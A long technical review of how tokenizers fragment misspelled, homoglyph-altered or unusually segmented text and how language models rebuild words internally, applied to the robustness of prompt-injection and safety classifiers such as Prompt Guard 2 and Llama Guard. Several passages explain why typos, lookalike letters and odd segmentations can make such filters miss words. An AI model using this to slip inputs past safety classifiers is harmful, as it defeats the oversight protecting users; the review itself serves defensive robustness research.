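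Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on unedited web text may well have a token for a common misspelling such as *teh*. The training data may also contain several tokenizations of the same word. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) examined a sixth of the Pile, a public text collection used to train the language model GPT-J. Differences in capitalization alone gave a frequent word up to six tokenizations. The expected number rose to about 13 when preceding spaces and one-letter misspellings were included. This count is slightly too high, since a string such as *prohection* could be a misspelling of either *projection* or *protection*.

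### Four ways to measure splitting

Token-edit distance compares two versions of a text. Researchers more often want to know how finely a tokenizer splits text in general, and the usual measure for this is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) writes it as

$$F=\frac{T}{W}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in a text and $W$ the number of words. A fertility of 1 means that the vocabulary contains every word of the text.

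Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, doesn't show how the splits are distributed. It is 1.5 if a tokenizer splits five words out of ten into two tokens each, and also if it splits only one of the ten, but into six tokens. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) therefore also reports the share of words that the tokenizer splits, which in these examples would be 50% and 10%. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokenizers of mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) and XGLM (a multilingual language model from Meta) both split 52% of Turkish words. But mBERT's fertility was 1.99 and XGLM's 1.69, so a split word became about 2.9 tokens on average with mBERT and 2.3 with XGLM.

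A length ratio divides one token count by another. *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages* (2024) describes a version that compares two tokenizers on the same text. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) made this kind of comparison on Wikipedia articles in the EU's official languages. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 50% more tokens than the median model; the gap was 11% in Bulgarian and 92% in German. The ratio can also compare two spellings under one tokenizer. For *lowset* (5 tokens) and *lowest* (2 tokens), it is 2.5.

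A length ratio of 1 doesn't mean that nothing has changed. Altıntaş and colleagues list how several tokenizers split *doctor* and the typo *doctro*, which gives the following values:

| Tokenizer | *doctor* | *doctro* | Length ratio | Token-edit distance | Distance divided by original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc, ##tro | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro | 2 | 2 | 2 |
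| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

ByT5, a Google model, uses single bytes as tokens, so a typo can't break up a long token. The typo changes two tokens for both ByT5 and GPT-4o, but four of ByT5's six tokens stay the same, while none of GPT-4o's do. Researchers often divide token-edit distance by the length of the original sequence to account for this difference.

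Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is undefined for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words, so *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counts tokens per character instead. Even where fertility is defined, a high value can have more than one cause. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) argues that the metric can't distinguish splits that the language makes necessary from splits caused by a poor choice of vocabulary.

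### Changes that resemble fragmentation

A non-canonical segmentation splits a word into different tokens than usual without changing its spelling. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) gives the example of *probable*, which a model normally receives as one token but could also receive as *prob* + *able*. A user can't cause this by typing, so a researcher has to feed the tokens to the network directly.

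Researchers can separate the effect of splitting a word from the effect of misspelling it by giving a model the correct spelling in more tokens than usual. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses the word *young*, normally one token, and the typo *youneg*, which becomes *you* + *neg*. The control is the correct word split into two tokens, *y* + *oung*. Both inputs have the same length, so if the model handles them differently, the extra token can't be the reason.

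An unusual split into tokens can lower a model's accuracy even when the text is spelled correctly. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions, using random non-canonical segmentations of the text. On the easier set, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points for Qwen-2.5, 12.6 for Llama-3.1 and 37.0 for OLMo-2, so the effect can vary widely between models of similar size.

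The Latin *o* and the Cyrillic *о* look the same in most fonts but have different codes. If one replaces the other, a reader sees no error, but the tokenizer receives a different string. BPE may split the word around the substituted letter, much as it does with a typo. A WordPiece tokenizer whose vocabulary lacks the letter replaces the whole word with one unknown token, so the word disappears without increasing the number of tokens. In tests on English questions by Altıntaş and colleagues, models lost an average of 11% of their correct answers when the questions contained lookalike letters.

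Dropping a word removes its tokens and normally leaves the other tokens unchanged. If *not* is a single token, removing it from "The library does not open on Sunday" gives a token-edit distance of 1 but reverses the meaning.

A typing error can also produce another real word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", and 6 of the 14 models they compared then failed the question. *Week* and *weak* are both single tokens, so the error replaced one token with another and didn't split the word into fragments.

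### Fragmentation without a spelling error

Fragmentation is defined relative to a word's usual form, which works well for typos but less well for words whose usual form is already split into several tokens. A correctly spelled rare surname may take four or five tokens. It doesn't count as fragmented under this definition, but the network receives the same sort of uninformative pieces as it does for a misspelled common word.

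Compounds show why the definition refers to the tokens' meaning as well as their number. If a tokenizer splits *toothbrush* into *tooth* and *brush*, the word has two tokens, but both are useful. Whether a technical term is split into useful pieces can depend on the tokenizer. For "Dihydrogen sulfur tetraoxide", a systematic name for sulfuric acid, Altıntaş and colleagues report that Gemma-2's tokenizer returns *Di*, *hydrogen*, *sulfur*, *tetra* and *oxide*, which is close to how a chemist would divide it. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the first word into *D*, *ih*, *yd* and *rogen*. In English, a split like this usually indicates a typing error, but this word is spelled correctly.

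Turkish is harder still, because it builds long words by adding suffixes to a stem. The word *saatteki*, roughly "in the hour", is *saat* ("hour") plus suffixes. The tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma-2 both split it into *sa*, *atte* and *ki*, which cuts through the stem. Learners of Turkish may write *saatdeki* by mistake, and the same tokenizers split that into *saat*, *de* and *ki*, which are more meaningful pieces. mBERT's tokenizer splits the misspelling into two pieces and the correct spelling into three. Counting tokens would therefore not identify *saatdeki* as the error.

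Splitting one word into cleaner pieces doesn't guarantee a better result, though. Across Turkish grammatical errors as a whole, the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer lost 29% of its correct answers, the most of the 14 models and more than twice the 13% average.

Entire languages can have high fertility. Even mBERT's tokenizer, which has the lowest average fertility in the TokSuite comparison, uses 1.15 tokens per word in English, 1.53 in Farsi and 1.99 in Turkish. Developers can narrow the gap by training a tokenizer on a balanced mix of languages. The tokenizer of Teuken, a European language model, had fertility similar to or lower than that of related tokenizers in 19 of the 24 official EU languages. The effect was particularly strong in languages with long or complex words, such as Finnish, German and Hungarian.

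*LAMB* (2026) compared 12 tokenizers on Latin and found that lower fertility, meaning fewer tokens per word, went with higher scores on tasks such as identifying parts of speech, with a correlation of −0.94. The paper suggests that part of this link may come from the training text. A tokenizer built from text with little Latin will split Latin words finely, and a network trained on the same text will also learn little Latin. High fertility may therefore reflect scarce data as much as it causes poor results. The paper's own model had the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and still did well.

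An input filter can't rely on a high number of tokens per word alone to detect tampered prompts, because it would also flag correct Turkish, chemistry homework and prompts containing unusual names.

### How far typos disturb the token sequence

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured token-edit distance on English text for five tokenizers. They altered the text in two ways. In one version they replaced each character with a random one with a probability of 10%, and in the other they dropped each word with a probability of 10%. They then divided the token-edit distance by the number of tokens in the original text:

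| Tokenizer | After dropping 10% of words | After replacing 10% of characters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |

Replacing characters disturbed the token sequence six to ten times as much as dropping words did. The ratio fell towards four at higher rates of noise, so the paper gives an overall range of four to ten.

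The range compares equal rates of noise, not single edits, although Tao and colleagues sometimes describe it as the effect of a single character substitution. Changing one character affected 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and dropping one word affected 1.0 to 1.7. A single typo is therefore perhaps two or three times as disruptive as a single missing word, not ten times.

These figures differ because a word has several characters, so replacing 10% of characters affects far more than 10% of words. In a five-letter word, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. Character noise at that rate alters about four times as many words as word dropout removes, and it changes more tokens per affected word. At a rate of 30%, 83% of five-letter words contain an error, which is less than three times the share that dropout removes. This explains at least part of the fall in the ratio at higher rates.

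Another experiment in the paper supports this account. Tao and colleagues kept the share of corrupted characters constant but grouped the errors into blocks. The token-edit distance per token was 0.73 with isolated errors but only 0.36 with blocks of 12 characters, because the same number of wrong characters fell into fewer words.

Random substitution at a rate of 10% is much harsher than normal typing. It puts a wrong character into two out of five medium-length words, and the new character can be any character, not just a neighbour on the keyboard. The figures are most useful for comparing tokenizers and are of little use for estimating the effect of an ordinary user's typos.

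Token-edit distance also doesn't measure the change in a text's representation, the vector an encoder turns it into. Tao and colleagues found that at the same token-edit distance, editing words moved the representation about three times as far as editing characters. This may be because a misspelled word, unlike a missing one, still carries some of its meaning. The threefold difference roughly offsets the larger token-edit distance of a single typo. If the shift grew in proportion to the distance, one typo would move the representation about as far as one missing word.

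SentencePiece had the highest ratio and byte-level BPE the lowest. The SentencePiece vocabulary tested here comes from T5 and uses Unigram, as Prompt Guard probably does. The result is only weak evidence against Meta's filters, because it covers a single vocabulary, with 32,000 entries against 250,000 for the base model of the larger Prompt Guard 2. The ratios also exaggerate the differences, since part of the gap arises because dropped words had a smaller effect in the first two rows. Under character noise alone, the highest distance is only 30% above the lowest.

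### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Neither token counts nor comparisons of existing models can show whether a tokenizer makes a model more or less reliable. Existing models such as Llama and Qwen also differ in training text, architecture and length of training. Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite to remove these differences. They trained 14 language models that are identical except for their tokenizers, each taken from a well-known model. Each model has about one billion parameters outside its embedding table and was trained on about 100 billion tokens from the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. If two vocabularies shared a token, its embedding started with the same values in both models.

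The test consists of about 5,000 multiple-choice items, most of which derive from 40 easy questions such as "The capital of France is". The researchers chose questions that most of the models could answer. Native speakers then altered them in ways that occur in practice, including typos, missing accents, scanning errors, foreign keyboards, informal language and unusual formatting. The score is the relative drop in accuracy,

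$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

so a model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20. The table gives the results, with each model under the name of the tokenizer it borrowed:

| Tokenizer | Algorithm | Vocabulary | Accuracy on clean questions | Average drop | Drop on English typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Own method | 32,000 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
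| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| BLOOM | BPE | 250,680 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| ByT5 | Bytes | 259 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 32,064 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 | BPE in the released software | 256,128 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
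| Qwen-3 | BPE | 151,646 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Aya | BPE | 255,029 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Tekken | BPE | 130,000 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

TokenMonster has the smallest average drop, although its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text. Its algorithm looks ahead and can revise where it splits the text, and it limits how many different token sequences the same word can have. For instance, it treats *hello* the same with or without a preceding space. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result, but they didn't test this separately.

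TokenMonster's lead is also smaller than it looks, because its model had the lowest accuracy on clean questions and so had fewer correct answers to lose. Multiplying the averages suggests that it got about 63% of the altered questions right, compared with 62% for Tekken, the tokenizer with the largest drop. This estimate is rough because the averages weight the kinds of question differently, but the operator of a filter cares more about accuracy on altered text than about the drop from the clean score.

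Most of the other differences are close to the noise level. When the researchers retrained the Llama-3.2 model from different random starting values, its average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27, and the average drops of nine of the 14 tokenizers fall within that range. Results for single categories are even less certain, because the 1,180 English items cover 42 kinds of alteration. That leaves about 28 items per category, so one answer can change a category's drop by almost 0.04.

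ByT5 is a natural test of whether fragmentation causes the losses, because a byte-level model can't fragment a word. On English spelling errors, such as wrong vowels and common misspellings, its drop was 0.06, the smallest of any model and below the average of 0.14. On English typos its drop was 0.17, slightly worse than the average of 0.15. A model that avoids fragmentation can evidently still do worse on misspelled words, since it has to recognize an unfamiliar series of letters.

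It also makes text much longer. ByT5 used 4.40 tokens per English word, so a window of 512 tokens, the size of Prompt Guard 2's, would hold about 116 words, compared with about 445 at mBERT's 1.15 tokens per word. In training, the same number of tokens covered 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM. The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the differences in robustness, though. Four models that the researchers retrained on identical text had average drops between 0.23 and 0.25.

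Fertility doesn't explain the differences between the models' drops either. ByT5 has the highest average fertility in the comparison and mBERT the lowest, but their average drops are similar, at 0.22 and 0.24. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between such measures and the results. This is compatible with the strong correlation in Latin, which was based on how differently trained models scored on clean text.

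The results don't show that any one tokenization algorithm is more robust than another. Among the BPE tokenizers, the average drop ranges from 0.22 to 0.27 and the drop on English typos from 0.08 to 0.24, and the Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers fall within both ranges. XGLM's good average isn't evidence that Unigram is better, because it depends on a single category, text in decorative Unicode characters, which XGLM's tokenizer converts to plain letters before splitting. Without that category, XGLM and Qwen-3, which uses BPE, have the same average drop, 0.23.

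Real tokenizers also differ in several ways at once. GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 both use BPE, but they have different vocabulary sizes, training texts and rules for contractions, and any of these might explain their different results on typos. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to train new tokenizers and change one feature at a time, which TokSuite did not attempt. Until someone does, knowing whether a filter uses Unigram or BPE will not help an operator much in predicting how it will handle misspelled prompts.

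## How a network rebuilds a word from its pieces

If a tokenizer splits *unhappiness* into *un*, *h* and *appiness*, the network starts with three vectors, none of which represents the whole word. LLMs still handle most such words correctly because their early layers combine the pieces into one representation. Researchers call this detokenization.

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and gives some positions more weight than others. The feed-forward part then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector at that position, and researchers call this running total the hidden state. For *unhappiness*, the process goes roughly like this:

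1. The embedding table supplies one vector for each of the three tokens.
2. In the early layers, attention adds information about *un* and *h* to the hidden state at *appiness*.
3. Feed-forward layers turn this mixture into a representation of *unhappiness*.
4. Later layers use that representation and give the first two pieces little weight.

A generative model reads from left to right, so it forms the word at the last token, the only position with access to all three pieces. The hidden state at *un* can't contain anything about *appiness*, which comes later.

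### Reading a word out of a hidden state

Most experiments on detokenization use Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. Its hidden states are lists of 4,096 unlabelled numbers. The simplest way to find out which word a hidden state represents is to compare it with the vectors in the embedding table, a variant of a method called the logit lens. If a researcher feeds the model *cats* as *ca* + *ts*, and the hidden state at *ts* is closest to the table's vector for *cats*, the network has rebuilt the word.

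The logit lens can't identify *unhappiness*, because the table has no vector for it. For such words researchers use Patchscopes, a method in which the model decodes its own hidden state. They prompt the model to repeat a word, and insert the hidden state where that word's embedding would normally go. If the model writes *unhappiness*, that one hidden state was enough to identify the word.

*From Tokens to Words* applied both methods to Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, always at the last token of the word:

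| Words | Method | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally one token, split artificially | Logit lens | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Normally one token, split by a typo | Logit lens | about 40% | 66% |
| Normally several tokens | Patchscopes | 64% | 77.4% |

The researchers conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They also turned the recovered vectors into new entries in the embedding table without retraining the rest of the model. With about 10,000 words added, the model predicted the next token of Wikipedia text with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% before.

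The inner lexicon has gaps, however. Patchscopes couldn't recover 22.6% of the multi-token words from any layer. The model may still represent these words, but in a form that Patchscopes can't decode or spread over several positions. Failures seem to be more common where the model has seen less text. When the researchers looked for words to add to the vocabulary, they recovered about 73% of candidates from English Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and only 16% from Arabic Wikipedia.

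Another test in the paper suggests that rare words are harder to rebuild. The researchers took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical word endings last. They used a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by the hidden state at the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. The real words it misclassified were often rare or complex, such as *Unitarianism*, and the nonwords it misclassified tended to resemble real words, such as *nonwith*. At the second-to-last token, its accuracy was only 61%, as expected if the word isn't complete until its final token.

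### How attention gathers the pieces

The attention weights in Llama 2 7B fit this account. *From Tokens to Words* compared 5,571 two-token words with single-token words. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the second token of a split word gave more weight to the first than a single-token word gave to the token before it. In layers 3 to 17, it gave less.

Attention still has to find the right piece. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how this works in GPT-2, using only the learned weights of its first attention layer and no input text. The vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position embedding $p_i$, divided by a scaling factor $\sigma_i$. Each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) then scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$:

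$$s_{ij}=x_iWx_j^{\top}+b\,x_j^{\top},\qquad x_i=\frac{e_i+p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms, and two of them do much of the work. The term with $e_iWe_j^{\top}$ depends on which two tokens are involved, apart from the scaling. For the token *iens*, one head scores *sap* highest of the entire vocabulary, which would complete *sapiens*, and *Al* second, for *Aliens*. For *tarian*, another head picks *Liber*. The term with $p_iWp_j^{\top}$ depends on the two positions and helps to favour nearby tokens. Together they direct attention to a token that is both close and a plausible partner.

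Only some heads do this. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each of the layer's twelve heads separates tokens that form a pair from tokens that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best head scored 0.88 and the worst 0.29. The same heads also join the parts of a name, such as *Peter* and *Jackson*, so detokenization isn't limited to single words.

A layer's weights show what it can do, but not how much it affects the result. Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by changing the computation. They took words that Llama 2 normally receives as one token, such as *poor* and *error*, and fed them to the model in two pieces, *po* + *or* and *err* + *or*. They measured how well the model rebuilt each word with canonicity, the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state for the one-token version, near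 the end of the network. Canonicity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The split of *poor* scored 0.91, and the split of *error* only 0.48.

The model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity scores, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. When the model received *advanced* as *advance* + *d*, the likely continuations included *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*.

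The two example words end in the same piece, *or*. Any difference at that position must therefore come from the first piece, by way of attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention layer from the *poor* run into the *error* run and let the model finish. They then measured how much closer the result had moved to *poor*:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{c_{\text{success}}-c_{\text{before}}}$$

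where $c$ is the similarity to the one-token version of *poor*. At layer 1, the average over many such pairs rose from 0.44 to 0.69, and successful splits scored 0.91. The swap therefore closed 0.25 / 0.47, or 53%, of the gap, more than a swap at any other attention layer. Copying from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

The same swap closed only 6% of the gap for pairs of ordinary words such as *the cat* and *a cat*, versus 51% for split words on a comparable measure. Layer 1 attention also works on normal text, but its output matters far more when a word is split.

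### How feed-forward layers complete the word

To isolate the feed-forward part, Busigin and Pinter used pairs that begin with the same piece, such as *folder* and *food*, both split after *fo*. Attention carries almost the same information in both runs of these pairs, and swapping its output closed only 1% of the gap. Swapping the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention also closed 53% with the earlier pairs, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together to explain the whole process.

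*From Tokens to Words* had already reached a similar conclusion by removing feed-forward outputs. The researchers split words such as *eating* into *eat* + *ing* and found that in about 5% of layers, the feed-forward output at *ing* resembled the vector for *eating*. Setting those outputs to zero cut the share of recovered words from 85% to 18%, whereas zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect.

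With country names split in two, Llama 2 named the capital in 88% of cases. Removing random feed-forward outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

*From Tokens to Words* describes the feed-forward layers as a memory from which the model retrieves the word, but Busigin and Pinter argue that these layers blend the pieces gradually. When they multiplied the layer 1 feed-forward output by factors between 0 and 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the sudden jump they would expect from a lookup.

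That experiment doesn't settle the question, because it scales a vector that the layer has already computed. Even if the layer had looked the word up, adding a growing share of that vector could produce a smooth curve. *From Tokens to Words* also describes its lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word, so the two accounts are closer than they appear.

Whether the network looks words up or blends their pieces would matter for predicting its errors. With lookup, it may fail completely on a word missing from its store, while blending should produce a representation that gets gradually worse. Averages over thousands of words can't easily distinguish the two, since a steady decline in the average could come from a growing number of complete failures.

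*From Tokens to Words* finds readable words from about layer 5 onwards, but Busigin and Pinter put the main step at layer 1, probably because the two papers measured different things. By layer 2, the hidden state of a two-token word contains most of what the rest of the network needs to rebuild the word, although that state may not yet look like the word's own vector.

Words split into more tokens take more layers to rebuild. A word split into six tokens took until layer 6 to reach the point that a word split into two reached at layer 2. The middle tokens pass on information from the first token, each about one layer later than the token before it.

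Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve generative models they tested, which ranged from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers needed to rebuild a word depended on how the model represents token order. Models with rotary embeddings, which make attention depend directly on the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers for a two-token word. Llama 2 is one of these. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. The number of parameters didn't explain this difference.

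Early layers also indicate whether detokenization will succeed. A simple linear test on the hidden state at layer 2 of Llama 2 separated the best-rebuilt fifth of splits from the worst fifth with a score of 0.94, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above. For words in normal sentences, the score was 0.97. These scores are somewhat inflated because the test didn't have to classify the middle 60%. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a test to flag badly rebuilt words before the model answers.

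All of these interventions require words that have a one-token version, so they can't use the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers normally split.

### Words with typing errors

A typo makes detokenization harder because the pieces no longer spell the word. That is why, in Llama 2, the logit lens recovered far fewer words with a typo than words that were artificially split. Each typo was a single error, such as a missing letter or a swap of two adjacent letters. An experiment that splits correctly spelled words will therefore probably overestimate how well a model copes with misspellings.

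*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for parts of a network that respond to the misspelling itself. A neuron here is a single value inside a feed-forward layer. The researchers gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, *cygnet*. They then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. With the control described earlier, in which the word is correct but split, this gave three versions of each definition. Each neuron received the score

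$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on each version. A high score means that the neuron is more active on the typo than on either correctly spelled version. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

They then switched off these neurons in three sizes of Gemma 2 and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random neurons. The table gives the share of correct answers. Clean text starts at 1.00 because the test includes only definitions that each model could solve.

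| Model | Text | No change | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | One typo | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | One typo | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | One typo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The name "typo neurons" is too narrow, because these neurons appear to help the model understand text in general. Switching them off lowered the 2B model's performance by 14 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did, on both misspelled and clean text. The difference was 6 points on both for the 9B model, and 3 points on misspelled text and 2 on clean text for the 27B model. The researchers likewise suggest that the neurons process grammar or word structure as well as typos.

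Their location is more informative. Gemma 2 has many of them in its early layers, where detokenization takes place, while Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 have many in their late layers. All three families also have many in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with the wider context. The researchers therefore think that models use the rest of the sentence to work out a misspelled word, much as a person probably does when reading "a youneg swan". They say the attention heads that respond to typos also draw on a broad range of context rather than focusing on particular tokens.

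### How much accuracy survives an unusual segmentation

If networks can rebuild words from unfamiliar pieces, they should still work when an entire prompt arrives in a non-canonical segmentation. The school science questions mentioned earlier were part of a larger test by Zheng and colleagues, who gave the same three models 20 English benchmarks, including general knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension. In one condition they picked a random segmentation among all those finer than the canonical one. In the other they split the text into single characters. Retention is the score on the altered input as a percentage of the normal score:

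| Model | Random, all tests | Characters, all tests | Random, multiple choice | Characters, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 59.2% |

Qwen-2.5 keeps nine tenths of its score on text split into single characters, even though its tokenizer almost never splits words that way. The models with higher accuracy on normal input also keep more of their score, so stronger models seem to be more robust, though three models are too few to establish this.

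Retention makes multiple-choice results look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On a set of difficult school science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random segmentation, a retention of 51%. But most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. OLMo-2's lead over guessing therefore fell from 52 points to less than 15, a loss of over two thirds.

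Zheng and colleagues produced segmentations of different lengths by making the tokenizer skip some of its merges at random, and average retention fell as the number of tokens rose. In a few tasks, however, a different split improved accuracy. Llama-3.1's accuracy at counting letters in words rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received single characters. On sums with ten-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left.

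Before instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to respond to requests, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 answered character-level prompts with misspelled and often incomprehensible text. After tuning, they wrote normally. Zheng and colleagues repeated the tuning on a smaller model, changing one feature at a time, and found that the improvement depended on training data that clearly separated the request from the reply. When the researchers ran the two together without markers, the share of correctly spelled words in the replies fell from 79% to 7%.

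The base models seem to process unusual segmentations better than their responses show. When Zheng and colleagues split words into unusual pieces and asked Llama-3.1 to repeat each word and correct any typos, the base version succeeded in 90.8% of cases and the tuned version in 92.0%. Neither could tell an unusual segmentation from a real misspelling, scoring 48.2% and 55.8% on a two-way choice where guessing would give 50%. The researchers think a base model treats the odd tokens as typing errors and continues in the same style, whereas a tuned model has learned to write fluently whatever the request looks like.

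This is mildly encouraging for filters. A filter that outputs only a label needs to recognize words well but doesn't need to write fluent text, and the ability to recognize words seems to develop before instruction tuning. However, the evidence is a test on single words in one model family.

### Differences between languages

English is a favourable case because tokenizers and networks have usually seen so much of it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages, with six sets of questions and three instruction-tuned models. The table shows the average loss relative to the score with canonical segmentation:

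| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In English, by comparison, Llama-3.1 lost 12.3% with random segmentation and 20.6% with single characters in tests by Zheng and colleagues. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions were different, but Ghosh and Jyothi's own tests also showed smaller losses in English than in many other languages. Losses grew with finer splits and were especially large for Basque and Dutch in some models.

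Languages that the tokenizer already splits finely tended to lose more. As with Latin, scarce training text may be part of the reason, which would also fit the low share of Arabic words recovered from Llama 2. Ghosh and Jyothi note that their study can't separate the possible causes.

Most of the loss remained when the tests used only non-canonical segmentations with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, which rules out input length as the main explanation. The unfamiliar pieces themselves must therefore impair the model, so an operator can't judge the damage from the token count alone.

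The losses also appear when a model doesn't have to write an answer. In another test, Ghosh and Jyothi took the hidden state at the end of a sentence and searched for the translation with the most similar hidden state. For all three models, the search found the correct translation less often when the input had a non-canonical segmentation. This test is closer to the task of a filter, which also judges a text from an internal representation of it.

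### What carries over to encoder classifiers

All the models in these experiments are generative, so the results should apply best to guard models, particularly those built on the same model families, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. But training a model to label prompts might change how it treats unusual pieces, and none of these studies tested a model after such training.

Encoder classifiers such as Prompt Guard 2 have the same two kinds of layer components, and only attention moves information between positions, so they must use attention to combine the pieces of a word. There is some evidence that attention in encoders favours nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier work on RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, which found that the model's learned position embeddings help direct attention to nearby tokens, as they do in GPT-2.

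An encoder probably forms the word in a different place than a generative model does. A generative model has to form it at the word's last token, but every position in an encoder can use the text on both sides, so the word could form at its first piece or at several pieces at once. It might never form in one place, because the output layer of a filter like Prompt Guard 2 uses the vector at the opening marker, which can collect information from each piece separately.

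The number of layers an encoder needs for detokenization is conjecture. In the twelve generative models, detokenization took up roughly the first 6% to 30% of the layers, which would be at most four layers in a twelve-layer filter. But if the absolute number of layers matters rather than the percentage, the five to ten layers that models with learned position vectors needed would take up much of the filter. BERT has such vectors, while DeBERTa, the basis of Prompt Guard 2, uses relative distances and might need fewer layers. Busigin and Pinter haven't tested their explanation for the difference, even in generative models.

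It is also unclear how many words an encoder can rebuild. The DagoBERT study described earlier suggests that BERT, at least, does not fully rebuild some words. Adding a hyphen after the prefix made more difference than it should have if BERT had fully recovered words like *unallowed* from their usual pieces.

Researchers could investigate this with the logit lens, which needs only hidden states and an embedding table. Patchscopes won't work on an encoder classifier, because the classifier generates no text. The test would be to split common words artificially, feed them to Prompt Guard 2 and use the logit lens to look for the whole word at every position and layer. Fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states so much that they no longer resemble the embeddings, so the same test on the original DeBERTa model would be a useful control.

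## Why a small classifier may miss a word it would otherwise recognize

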